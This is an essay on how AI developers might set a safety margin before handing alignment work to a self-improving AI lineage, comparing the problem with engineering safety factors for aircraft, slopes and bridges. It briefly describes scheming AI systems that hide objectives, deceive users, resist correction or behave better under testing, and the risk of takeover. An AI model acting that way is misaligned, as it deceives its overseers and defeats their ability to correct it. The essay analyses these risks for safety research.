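# Safety margins for AI alignment when the required threshold is unknown

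## The unknown threshold for a first AI system that builds its successors

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend. People have done most of this work so far, but AI systems now do a growing part of it, and some researchers expect that they will eventually build and align their own successors with little human help. One hope is that the first such system need not be perfectly aligned. If it starts out aligned well enough, it would find and repair its remaining faults, and the systems it builds would be at least as well aligned as it was. If it starts out worse than that, its faults may grow from one generation to the next. Engineers add a safety margin when they are unsure what load a structure will meet, and AI developers might do the same. But a margin is normally measured from a known point, and nobody knows how well aligned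 the first system must be.

### Why developers may hand over the work

Part of the shift toward AI systems that build their successors has already happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, possible and perhaps near, but not inevitable.

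Alignment research has begun to move the same way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that reduced ten alignment failures in small open models, using methods that did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The result covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and the experiments did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. But a system that aligns its successors would have to do open-ended work that no benchmark measures, and the alignment it produced would have to survive extensive further training.

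The main argument for going further is that developers may have little choice. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that avoiding reliance on AI decisions becomes less competitive as AI systems grow more capable. Beyond some level of capability, people can also no longer contain a misaligned system. Greenblatt calls full reliance "deference", meaning that AI systems do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks deferring in a rush carries huge risks and would much prefer that developers gain more time first.

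In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch how such a plan would work. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and are critics of the plan. Agent 0 works with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent 1, and together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps align and assess Agent 2 in the same way. People do a smaller share of the research each time. The handover is the point at which AI systems do most of the work of building and aligning their successors. The plan fails at once if Agent 0 is scheming, and it requires each step up in capability to be small enough for the older agent to manage.

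The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that if people fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher is their last piece of alignment work, and that first system is then either aligned or not.

### The basin hypothesis

An older argument, Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), gives a reason to think that the target for alignment is a region. If the target were a single exact point, Conitzer's verdict would leave almost no hope. Christiano uses "corrigibility" broadly to mean an AI system's willingness to accept correction. A corrigible system in this sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

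An AI system that builds another will ordinarily give it its own preferences. If those preferences are a slightly distorted copy of what people want, the successor inherits the distortion, and later copying errors may add to it. Christiano argued that a corrigible system instead prefers to build successors that share its overseers' preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseers would like the approximation to improve. Its successors therefore come closer to the overseers' preferences than it did, and a whole neighbourhood of starting points, called a basin of attraction, leads towards the same end. Christiano compared the AI systems to walkers along the bottom of a ravine, where others had pictured them on a balance beam. Christiano also called the account a simplification and "not at all formal", and granted that some small changes to a mind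 would still tip it off the beam.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Max Harms, who has a more modest reason for expecting a basin: an almost-corrigible system does not protect itself from modification, so its makers can finish making it corrigible. This argument only works while the makers are still correcting the system, and after a handover most of the correcting falls to the AI systems.

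Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference" applies the idea to that situation. An AI system is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make the systems it builds more so, without a takeover or other catastrophe along the way. Corrigibility alone is not enough, because a loyal system with poor judgement could raise capabilities faster than its alignment methods can keep up. Greenblatt considers it unclear how the basin works, how easily a system ends up in it and whether it exists at all, but is fairly confident that something like it exists and worries more that it may be very hard to reach. Greenblatt also writes that "we don't really know" what level would put a system safely inside it.

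Replying to Christiano, Wei Dai (2022) also argued in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that overseers are imperfect judges of what they value. They may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or be careless in dangerous new situations, and a corrigible AI system would faithfully serve the distorted preferences that result. To conclude that the human and the AI together are safe, one has to assume a second basin of attraction, around human values, that draws people with flawed values towards better ones. Dai asked how anyone could find out whether this basin exists, and how sure of it AI builders must be before they have done their duty.

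One commenter guessed that the basin is very narrow along some dimensions and very broad along others. Another doubted that its breadth matters much for technical research, since researchers would aim at the same values either way and a broad basin would only tolerate larger errors. That seems fair as advice on what to work on, but a developer deciding whether a particular system is good enough to take over needs to know how large an error is tolerable.

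The evidence does not settle much. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that formal results on goal preservation hold for idealised agents, that experiments have found alignment shifting over a limited sequence of updates, and that behaviour over longer sequences remains an open question. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model that points away from a basin. In it, alignment is costly to a lineage of AI systems, and the lineage occasionally needs restoring after shocks. Alignment persists only while the lineage depends on humans for that restoration and humans accurately direct it at aligned systems. When shocks are rare relative to the cost of alignment, the accuracy required of humans approaches 100%.

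This result comes from a model, and a firmly corrigible system might not respond to such pressures as the model assumes. But alignment persists in the model because of dependence on humans, which a handover reduces.

### Threshold, margin, floor and ceiling

Starting alignment, A, is how well aligned the first AI system is when developers entrust it with building and aligning its successors. If there is a basin, its edge is the threshold, T, the lowest starting alignment from which later systems stay aligned or improve instead of drifting away. The margin is the difference, A − T. The safety factor is the ratio, A/T; in engineering, it is the load that would cause failure divided by the expected load. On a scale from 0 to 100, a system with A = 84 has a margin of 14 points and a safety factor of 1.2 if T = 70. A single scale is a simplification, since alignment has several parts and a system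 can be strong in one and weak in another.

The threshold may depend on how capable the system is. Greenblatt expects that past some level, further capability makes sufficient alignment harder to achieve, partly because people find more capable systems harder to oversee. Imagine a chart with capability, C, along the bottom and alignment up the side, and suppose for illustration that a system is safe to hand over to if it lies on or above the line

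T = C + k,

where k is a number that nobody knows. A developer who starts from a given capability and reads upwards finds an alignment floor, the least alignment that is safe at that capability. A developer who starts from a given alignment and reads across finds a capability ceiling, the most capability that is safe at that alignment, which is A − k.

| If k is | Floor for a system with C = 60 | Ceiling for a system with A = 70 |
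|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 65 |
| 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 25 | 85 | 45 |

One developer may ask how well aligned a system of capability 60 has to be. Another may ask how capable a system they can trust when the best available methods reach an alignment of 70. Both questions depend on the unknown threshold k, so rephrasing one as the other doesn't help. The chart shows two ways to gain margin without knowing k, raising alignment (A) or holding capability (C) down. Holding capability down works only up to a point, because a system too weak to do alignment research cannot align its successors, however well aligned it is.

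### Four states of knowledge about the threshold

How a developer can use a margin depends on what they know about T. If they know that T is, say, 70, then only A is uncertain, and a margin of a few points covers the errors in measuring it.

In safety work, people more often have a probability distribution over T. If every value of T between 50 and 90 is equally likely, a system with A = 80 has a one in four chance of falling short, and raising A to 86 cuts that chance to one in ten. Certainty requires A = 90, but the developer can calculate the risk at any lower value and weigh it against the further work needed to reduce it.

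A developer may know only an upper bound on T, and not how likely the values below it are. If the bound is 90, a system at 93 has a margin of at least 3 points, and the true margin may be far larger. For a system at 80, the bound doesn't guarantee that the system meets the threshold, and the developer can't use it to calculate the risk that the system falls short.

Alternatively, the developer may know nothing about the threshold. Then any starting alignment might be too low, including the best anyone can reach. If no basin exists, there is no threshold on the scale.

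Someone who knows only a bound on the threshold, or nothing about it, faces deep uncertainty, where too little is known to defend any particular probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines the term as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of the system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes.

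Conitzer saw something very similar in October 2026, in a working group at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that included fixing cyber vulnerabilities, making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. Conitzer thinks the conditions diverged because the participants had different scenarios in mind. In RAND's terms, they lacked a shared model, so they had little chance of agreeing on odds.

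On present evidence, developers know almost nothing about T. Greenblatt says that scheming or otherwise egregiously misaligned systems are outside the Basin of Good Deference, which gives a lower bound on T but doesn't show that any starting point is good enough. Greenblatt also suggests the judgement and skill of top human experts as a reasonable target, but this is an informed guess, well short of a demonstrated upper bound. Two informed people could assign very different probability distributions to T, and neither would have data to settle the disagreement.

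### Why trial and error may not reveal the threshold

Engineers usually find a beam's breaking point by loading samples until they fail, and they then design the real beam to carry less. But when people hand AI development over to a system that builds its successors, a failure may come long after the mistake that caused it.

Suppose the alignment threshold T is 70, and each generation stands 1.2 times as far from it as the one before, on the same side. After five generations, a lineage that starts at 71 has risen only to about 72.5, and one that starts at 69 has fallen only to about 67.5. If an alignment test can be wrong by 5 points either way, a single round of tests is not guaranteed to distinguish the two lineages until the ninth generation, when they have reached about 75 and 65. These numbers are invented, and faster drift would show sooner. But the closer a failing system starts to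 the threshold, the longer its failure stays hidden, and developers would need such cases to locate T precisely. Anthropic describes a future in which rare misalignment compounds through successive models, becoming more frequent and less understood, and adds that people may be unable to build the tools that would show which trend they are on.

Better tests would help, but nobody can safely run the most important one, which is to give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty evaluations and experiments on deliberately flawed models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these judgements will contain errors that reviewers miss. They expect this to be worse when AI systems write the research, because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that humans are least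 likely to catch. Ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe may also all be wrong because they share one false assumption. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment can lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a similar case with a ship. A builder can test a new cargo ship in a lake as often as they like, fixing leaks and drag until it passes every test, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Most of the difficulty comes from the differences between lake and ocean, which the builder has to work out from theory because lake tests don't reveal them. An AI system faces its equivalent of the storm after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about its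 own aims. Developers can train away each bad behaviour they see, but they may not know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass their tests.

The essay concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. It bases that estimate on its author's own survey of how designs might go wrong, and acknowledges that this method is hard to apply without bias. Whether or not the estimate is right, lake tests can raise A and still reveal very little about T.

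Developers could rehearse a handover with weak systems, where failure does little damage. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can now test alignment methods reliably only on weaker-than-human systems, and that the methods may not carry over to systems beyond human level. The threshold may not carry over either. If it rises with capability, a rehearsal at capability 30 can reveal only the threshold at 30, and the developer still has to guess how much it rises between 30 and 60.

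Developers also cannot count on a second attempt. Greenblatt warns that a bad first deference can lead directly to catastrophe, without a period of slower progress in which developers could notice the problem. A system that is not corrigible generally has an incentive to interfere with attempts to find and fix its flaws, so after a failure that would show where the threshold lies, developers may be unable to go back. If many generations stayed well aligned, developers would have good evidence that T was no higher than the A they started from. This would be only an upper bound, and they would have it long after the decision it was needed for.

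## What an engineering safety factor assumes

People have probably always built things stronger than they needed to, but they began expressing the extra strength as a number, the safety factor, only in the nineteenth century. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Whether an AI developer could use such a number depends on how engineers arrived at theirs.

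### What the ratio measures

A safety factor is the failure load divided by the expected load, and it always refers to one type of failure. A steel beam can bend permanently under one heavy load or crack after a million light ones, and engineers may require a different factor for each. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Slope Stability* (2003) defines the factor for an earth slope as the soil's available resistance to sliding divided by the resistance needed to hold it in place. The slope should stand if the factor is above 1 and slide if it is below 1. In the ratio A/T, starting alignment corresponds to strength and the threshold to load.

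According to Hansson, standard accounts of structural mechanics say the extra strength is meant to compensate for five possible problems: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, flaws in the theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, for instance in the design. Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with statistics. The other three are errors in the theory or in its use, which are hard to correct for in a calculation because they can make the calculation itself wrong.

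Some engineers reject most of that list. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, NASA structural engineers who have often seen colleagues misuse the idea, say the aircraft factor covers loads above the design limit, the bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in the strength of the metal or errors in manufacturing. Spare strength may save a badly built aircraft by luck, but dealing with these problems requires competent analysts, tested material data and quality control.

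The two accounts are partly about different things. Spare strength can sometimes make up for a mistake, but Zipay and colleagues say designers should not count on it. The difference matters for alignment because the mistakes people worry about most are mistakes in the theory.

### Where the numbers came from

US regulations require a safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft. According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor was nominally 2.0 in the early 1920s, when engineers could not yet predict aerodynamic loads accurately. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Engineers chose the number because aircraft whose strength implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, not because they had derived it, and they kept it as they gathered experience with higher speeds, new materials and new manoeuvres. The Air Corps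 had already adopted the factor when it began using the aluminium alloy whose properties are popularly said to explain it.

Spacecraft use a safety factor of 1.4. Engineers proposed it for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, to be used with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programmes later adopted the 1.4 but lowered the 1.1 to 1.0 to save weight. To compensate, NASA added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads during ascent.

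For a new earth dam, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers requires a safety factor of at least 1.5 on the downstream slope in long-term use and 1.3 at the end of construction. It bases both numbers on several decades of its own practice. It often accepts less for an existing slope, because years without movement are firm evidence that the slope is stable under the conditions it has been through. The New Zealand Geotechnical Society (NZGS, 2024) traced the usual 1.5 for slopes to a 1943 textbook by Karl Terzaghi, who gave no detailed reason for it. The society found no author or authority that offered a mathematical basis for their minimum factors. Engineers base new targets on older ones and adjust them after large failures.

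For over fifty years, American highway engineers multiplied the expected load on a bridge by a factor that the code writers had chosen subjectively. *AASHTO LRFD* (ASPIRE, 2008) recounts that the bridges' performance later vindicated those choices. The newer code aims at a probability. According to AASHTO (2010), the association of American state highway officials, a bridge should have a chance of about 2 in 10,000 of exceeding its strength limit during a design life of 75 years. *Reliability Calibration of Bridge Design Code* describes one way to choose such a target, which is to calculate the reliability of typical spans that satisfy the existing code and base the target on the results. A target chosen this way still depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the old code.

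In all these fields, engineers started from a plausible number, built many structures with it, and adjusted it based on what happened. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, compare this to a blindfolded walker who looks for the highest point in a hilly landscape by feeling the slope at each step. The walker may end up somewhere good without being able to say why, but this method takes many steps, and the walker must be able to survive a wrong one.

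### Why a factor is not a probability

Two bridges can have the same safety factor and very different chances of collapse. Suppose that the mean strength is 200 and the mean load is 100, which gives a factor of 2. How often the load exceeds the strength depends on how much each of them varies. Engineers combine the two in the reliability index, β, which is the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) between the average margin and zero:

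β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here μR and σR are the mean and standard deviation of the strength, and μS and σS are those of the load. The chance of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. If both standard deviations are 20, β is 100/√800, or about 3.5, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 5,000. If the standard deviation is 50 for the strength and 30 for the load, β is 100/√3400, or about 1.7, and the chance of failure is about 4%, roughly 200 times higher, even though the safety factor is still 2.

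A larger factor can even go with a larger risk:

| Mean strength and load | Safety factor | Standard deviations | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 100 | 1.5 | 10 and 10 | 3.5 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 and 100 | 2 | 20 and 20 | 3.5 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 and 100 | 2 | 50 and 30 | 1.7 | about 4% |
| 300 and 100 | 3 | 100 and 30 | 1.9 | about 3% |

Real slopes show the same pattern. NZGS relies on work by Silva and colleagues, who used more than 75 projects over four decades to relate a slope's safety factor to its yearly chance of failure. They sorted the projects by engineering quality. In the best category, engineers sampled the ground continuously, had others review the analysis and supervised construction full time, while in the worst nobody investigated the site at all. For any given safety factor, slopes in the worst category are the most likely to fail.

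The formula assumes that strength and load are independent and normally distributed, and that engineers know their means and spreads. Independence often fails in small ways. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, gives the example of a concrete beam, which is stronger if it is deeper but then also has more of its own weight to carry. That kind of link does no harm in the formula and can even lower the risk. A link is dangerous when low strength tends to coincide with high load. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two (on a scale from −1 to 1), the risk in the second row of the table rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500.

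The shape of the distributions also matters, mostly where failures are rare. If strength and load in the second row follow lognormal curves, which stretch further on the high side, with the same means and spreads, the chance of failure rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,400. The same change in the third row only lowers it from about 4% to about 3%. Hansson points out that experiments on materials often produce too little data to tell similar curves apart, and considers this a major reason why engineers still use safety factors even where they would prefer probabilities.

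### Does only the probability matter?

In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), Freudenthal argued that strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single safety factor shows only roughly where the middle of that ratio's distribution lies. He thought the probability of failure should replace the safety factor, or at least be treated as its only rational measure.

The table supports this, since a bridge with a factor of 2 could have a risk of 1 in 5,000 or 4%. Somebody who hears only the factor cannot tell which, and would reasonably want to know.

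Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need both methods. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves. In most applications, however, uncertainty prevents it from yielding an objective probability of failure, and they regard safety factors as indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson had earlier given the example of a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, with an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. A good engineer would still install the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong.

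Engineers sometimes set safety factors higher than their risk calculations require. When the New Zealand Geotechnical Society calculated minimum factors from acceptable risks, its figures supported values of around 1.0 or 1.1 for some well-investigated slopes. It still set a floor of 1.2 wherever a failure would have medium or worse consequences, partly because designers and contractors occasionally make mistakes even when they work carefully.

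A calculated probability can also be badly wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Even if probability is the only rational measure of safety, people in the same programme disagreed about its value by a factor of a thousand.

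Freudenthal's side replies that ignorance can be given a probability too. Thoft-Christensen distinguishes the long-run frequency with which structures of some kind fail from the chance that one particular structure will. Once a structure is built, its strength is fixed, but the engineer doesn't know what it is. The probability that it will fail is therefore partly a degree of belief, which further tests will change. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that this approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers also rely on robust design and quality assurance. Different engineers' beliefs will end up close together if they have plenty of test data, but without it they can differ as much as the shuttle estimates did.

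If a danger is so obscure that nobody can put a probability on it, it is hard to justify a safety factor of 2 rather than 1.2 or 10. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise in which engineers choose an acceptable risk and then add an uncertainty factor for incomplete information, but somebody still has to choose the size of that factor by judgement. Long practice supports the established factors because it provides a rough record of how often things fail. Without such a record, a factor can lead to conclusions that the data do not support. In an invented example by Clausen and Cantwell, the customary factor of 10 permits a dose of a chemical that a statistical analysis could not show to be safe. Extra strength also protects against only some dangers. A thicker beam can carry heavier traffic, but it won't save a bridge if the river is washing away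 its foundations.

Freudenthal seems to have the better argument for structures that engineers build by the thousand, because the failure rate is what people care about and there are enough data to estimate it. Doorn and Hansson are right that a calculated probability would mean little for a first attempt at something new, such as a handover to AI systems. But in that case there is also no basis for deciding how large the safety factor should be.

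### What engineers know and AI developers do not

Engineers attach conditions to their safety factors. *NASA's Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* requires that the loads and the environment be well defined, that manufacturers follow standard process controls, and that test hardware resemble the flight hardware as closely as is practical. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers treats the right factor as dependent on the procedures engineers use to measure the soil and analyse the slope. A dam designed to the same factor of 1.5, but with the soil measured in some other way, may not be as safe as the Corps's.

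Calculating a safety factor requires both a failure point and an expected load. Engineers measure how much a structure can bear and estimate the load from traffic or flight data. For AI, starting alignment corresponds to the structure's strength, and the required threshold corresponds to the load. Developers can measure starting alignment to some extent, with the flaws already described, but they have no measurement of the threshold.

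Developers can do something like testing to destruction by pushing small models until their good behaviour breaks down, but such tests may not meet NASA's condition about representative hardware. Soil engineers have a similar problem with clay shales, a weak kind of rock for which laboratory tests can be misleading, and the Corps tells them to rely on detailed site investigations or large field tests instead. Developers could not run a full-scale field test of a handover without carrying out the handover itself.

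Aviation also has a long record of structures that were loaded beyond what they were designed for. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up after it flew into turbulence that greatly exceeded the design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, subjecting the people inside to up to 5 g, before the crew levelled out. Zipay and colleagues list both to show what a safety factor of 1.5 is for. AI developers have records of models that misbehaved, which can help them measure alignment better. But they have no record of handovers, successful or otherwise, so they have no starting alignments to compare with outcomes.

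Lastly, a safety factor assumes that materials stay much the same. Engineers know within measured limits how a given grade of aluminium behaves, and next year's batch will behave like this year's. A new generation of AI is more like a new material, and after a handover the previous generation will have made it. Engineers sometimes work with materials that change. Soil in an excavated slope, for example, swells and weakens as water pressure builds up, so they design for the weakened state. But they know which way the soil will change and where the change will end. Developers would need to learn the same things about a lineage of AI systems. A scheming AI system might also behave better during a test than afterwards, which a beam doesn't do.

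The independence assumption also looks doubtful. Some training methods could raise alignment and capability together. If the threshold rises point for point with capability, as in the earlier chart where T = C + k, training that adds 10 points of alignment and 8 of capability adds only 2 to the margin, like strengthening a beam when most of the new strength goes into carrying its own weight. Errors may also be linked. If developers use the same mistaken theory to interpret their alignment tests and guess the threshold, they may overestimate A and underestimate T, so that strength is low when the load is high. In the concrete numbers above, a link of that kind made failure ten times more likely.

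### What a factor of 2 would mean for an AI system

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a safety margin from its signatories, and a developer might want to express that margin as a number. Taken literally, a safety factor of 2 means that the system's measured alignment is twice the developer's estimate of the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 100, this is possible only if the estimate is 50 or less. If the estimate is 70, a perfect system has a safety factor of about 1.4.

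The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Zero load means no load in any unit, but the zero on an alignment test may be arbitrary. The earlier system had A = 84, T = 70 and a factor of 1.2. Adding 100 points to every score, including the threshold, would lower the factor to about 1.08 without changing the system. The margin would still be 14 points, so a developer who has an estimate of the threshold would do better to quote the margin than the factor.

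The announcement would not indicate the chance of failure unless the developer also knew how far off the two estimates might be. Engineering's experience with a factor of 2 would not carry over either. NASA's engineers have seen people use that factor without the conditions that justified it. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers early in the shuttle programme agreed that they could certify payload modifications by calculation alone, using a factor of 2.0, if the payload's original structure had already passed full load tests. Other projects used 2.0 for various untested parts, and eventually designers were citing it as a reason not to test load-bearing structures at all. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable and reject the idea of any factor that makes testing unnecessary. A developer who applied a factor of 2 to an untested handover would be relying on such a factor.

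The developer could also misuse a safety factor as Challenger's managers did. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket by a third of its radius. In an experiment, the seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that something was wrong and that nobody understood it. A developer would make the same mistake by finding that a model deceives its users in small ways and reasoning that it would take three times as much deception to spoil a handover.

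The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers considers large uncertainty combined with large consequences unacceptable, whatever the calculated safety factor. NZGS similarly does not accept any factor for some combinations of serious consequences and poor investigation. Slopes often fail because of conditions the engineers' model left out, so beyond some point a higher factor adds little, and NZGS asks for more investigation instead. A handover with an unknown threshold also seems to call for more investigation rather than a factor of 3 or 5.

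A factor of 2 could still be useful as a rule adopted in advance, to stop a developer from handing over to the first system that barely exceeds its best guess at the threshold. But people gradually relax rules like this. Feynman described how NASA had at first certified a shuttle engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. For some turbine blades, officials eventually set a limit of 1,375 seconds at an equivalent of full power, the point at which inspectors had found cracks, and then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. Outsiders could at least point to the cracked blades. If a developer under pressure cut its factor from 2 to 1.5, critics who knew no more about the threshold than the developer did would find it hard to show that 1.5 was too low.

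## Whether a margin can be set with no estimate of the threshold

An engineer choosing between a safety factor of 1.5 and one of 2 at least knows roughly what load the structure will carry. A developer who knows nothing about the threshold has no such figure to start from. There is a short argument that this makes a margin impossible:

1. A margin is a distance from the threshold, A − T.
2. To know that A exceeds T, a developer needs an upper bound on T, a value that T does not exceed, and A has to be above it.
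3. If the developer has no upper bound, T might be higher than A, however high A is.
4. Therefore the developer does not know of any starting alignment that is safe.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true, and each of them is open to some doubt.

### Testing the argument

A developer could try to measure the margin from something other than the threshold. Hansson gives the minimum distance between aircraft as an example of a safety margin. Air traffic controllers can maintain that distance because they know where both aircraft are. A developer likewise knows how well the best current model scores, and could require the first system in a lineage to score 20 points higher. Those 20 points will reassure a developer who thinks today's best model is almost good enough, but not one who thinks it is 50 points short. The rule raises A, but whether it produces a margin still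 depends on T.

The need for an upper bound is harder to dispute, because it is nearly a matter of definition. Anyone who knows that a system at 84 is good enough also knows that T is at most 84. Developers could get an upper bound without studying the threshold first. A proof that one particular system would keep all its successors aligned would provide one, although nobody has such a proof.

If "know" means certainty, the conclusion is true, but it is also true of every bridge. Hansson points out that people know exact probabilities only in textbook cases, such as fair dice and roulette wheels, and that when they use probabilities to make other decisions, they have chosen to simplify. A developer who will accept a small risk needs only good reason to think that T is below A, not certainty.

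The claim that T might always be higher is false on a scale with a maximum. If alignment runs from 0 to 100 and a threshold exists, T is at most 100. This is little help, because a developer relying on this limit alone would need a perfect system and a test that could recognise one. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, an introduction to a decision theory described below, similarly notes that probabilities cannot exceed 1, but that this limit comes from the definition of probability, not from knowledge of the event. Other scales have no maximum. For instance, developers might score a system by the average number of tasks it completes between serious betrayals of their intentions, which could always be higher.

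A very high threshold may also be possible only in the sense that nothing rules it out. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) cites Hume's point that no argument can prove stones will still fall tomorrow, and Locke's remark about a man who perishes because he refuses to use his legs when he has no wings. Ben-Haim, an engineer, calls this epistemic paralysis and thinks that people with decisions to make have a duty to avoid it. But nobody has observed a handover, so there is no track record like the one for falling stones. Some people who study the subject also take very high thresholds seriously, and some of them doubt that any reachable starting point would be good enough.

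So the argument is sound for a developer who knows nothing about T and wants a guarantee. But developers can settle for less than a guarantee, and they can get several kinds of information about T that are weaker than an estimate of its value.

### An upper bound

An upper bound lets a developer choose a safe starting alignment without using probabilities. The mathematician Abraham Wald formalized this kind of worst-case reasoning in 1945. His rule, called maximin, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates it with a choice among envelopes, only one of which may be opened. Maximin picks an envelope that holds either 201 or 202 dollars over one that holds either 2 dollars or one of five much larger sums, the largest being 500 million. Sniedovich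 defends the rule's place in decision theory but grants that it is extremely conservative and can lead people to pay far too much for protection.

With an upper bound of 90 on the threshold, a developer using maximin accepts any system above 90 and rejects any system below it, even if the true threshold is 55. Without a bound, the worst outcome of every handover is failure, so a system at 99 ranks no higher than a system at 30. If the developer has a safe alternative, maximin then rules out every handover, as would the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. If refusing could also end in catastrophe, all the options tie and maximin provides no basis for choosing between them. Ben-Haim therefore recommends worst-case methods only where an analyst can name a meaningful worst case. Including everything that the laws of science allow may make the analysis too conservative to be useful.

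A meaningful bound on the threshold T would have to come from some knowledge of what the work requires, and the most natural source is a comparison with people. As a baseline, Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes that the outcome should be as acceptable as if the work were done by emulated minds of a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. If such a group would succeed, an AI system as well aligned as its members is above the threshold.

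One objection is that safety researchers disagree strongly about what to do, so a typical researcher's judgement cannot be good enough. Greenblatt replies that people would have the same disagreements if they did the work themselves. Greenblatt also expects that errors of judgement within the range of reasonable experts would make the work perhaps five times slower but wouldn't ruin it. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather leave the work to human researchers. It doesn't show that those researchers would succeed, and Greenblatt allows that someone might think the risk is high whoever does the work.

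The comparison also extrapolates far beyond human experience. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, the equivalent of a decade or two of human work, and these numbers could grow massively as the systems build successors. No group of people has faced such conditions, so there is no record of one staying true to its purpose under them. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty lies in safely matching top human experts for any reasonable period, such as a month, and that extending the month to a decade is easier. If that guess is wrong, a system could be as trustworthy as the best researchers and still fall below T.

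### A probability distribution

Suppose a developer can assign probabilities to T and will accept a 1% chance that A falls short. The target is then the value that T has a 1% chance of exceeding. This value depends on the upper tail of T's distribution, so the developer may be confident about the median and still have little idea of the target.

Suppose alignment is measured in tasks between serious betrayals, and the median for T is 1,000 tasks. If T follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds *a* times its median is 2 to the power −*a*, so each further 1,000 tasks halves the risk. To bring the risk down to 1%, *a* has to be log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which makes the target about 6,600 tasks. If T instead follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which has a much longer tail, that chance is 1/(2*a*). For a risk of 1%, *a* has to be 50, which makes the target 50,000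 tasks.

| Distribution of T | Target for a 10% risk, in multiples of the median | For a 1% risk | For a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from zero to twice the median | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Pareto with exponent 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

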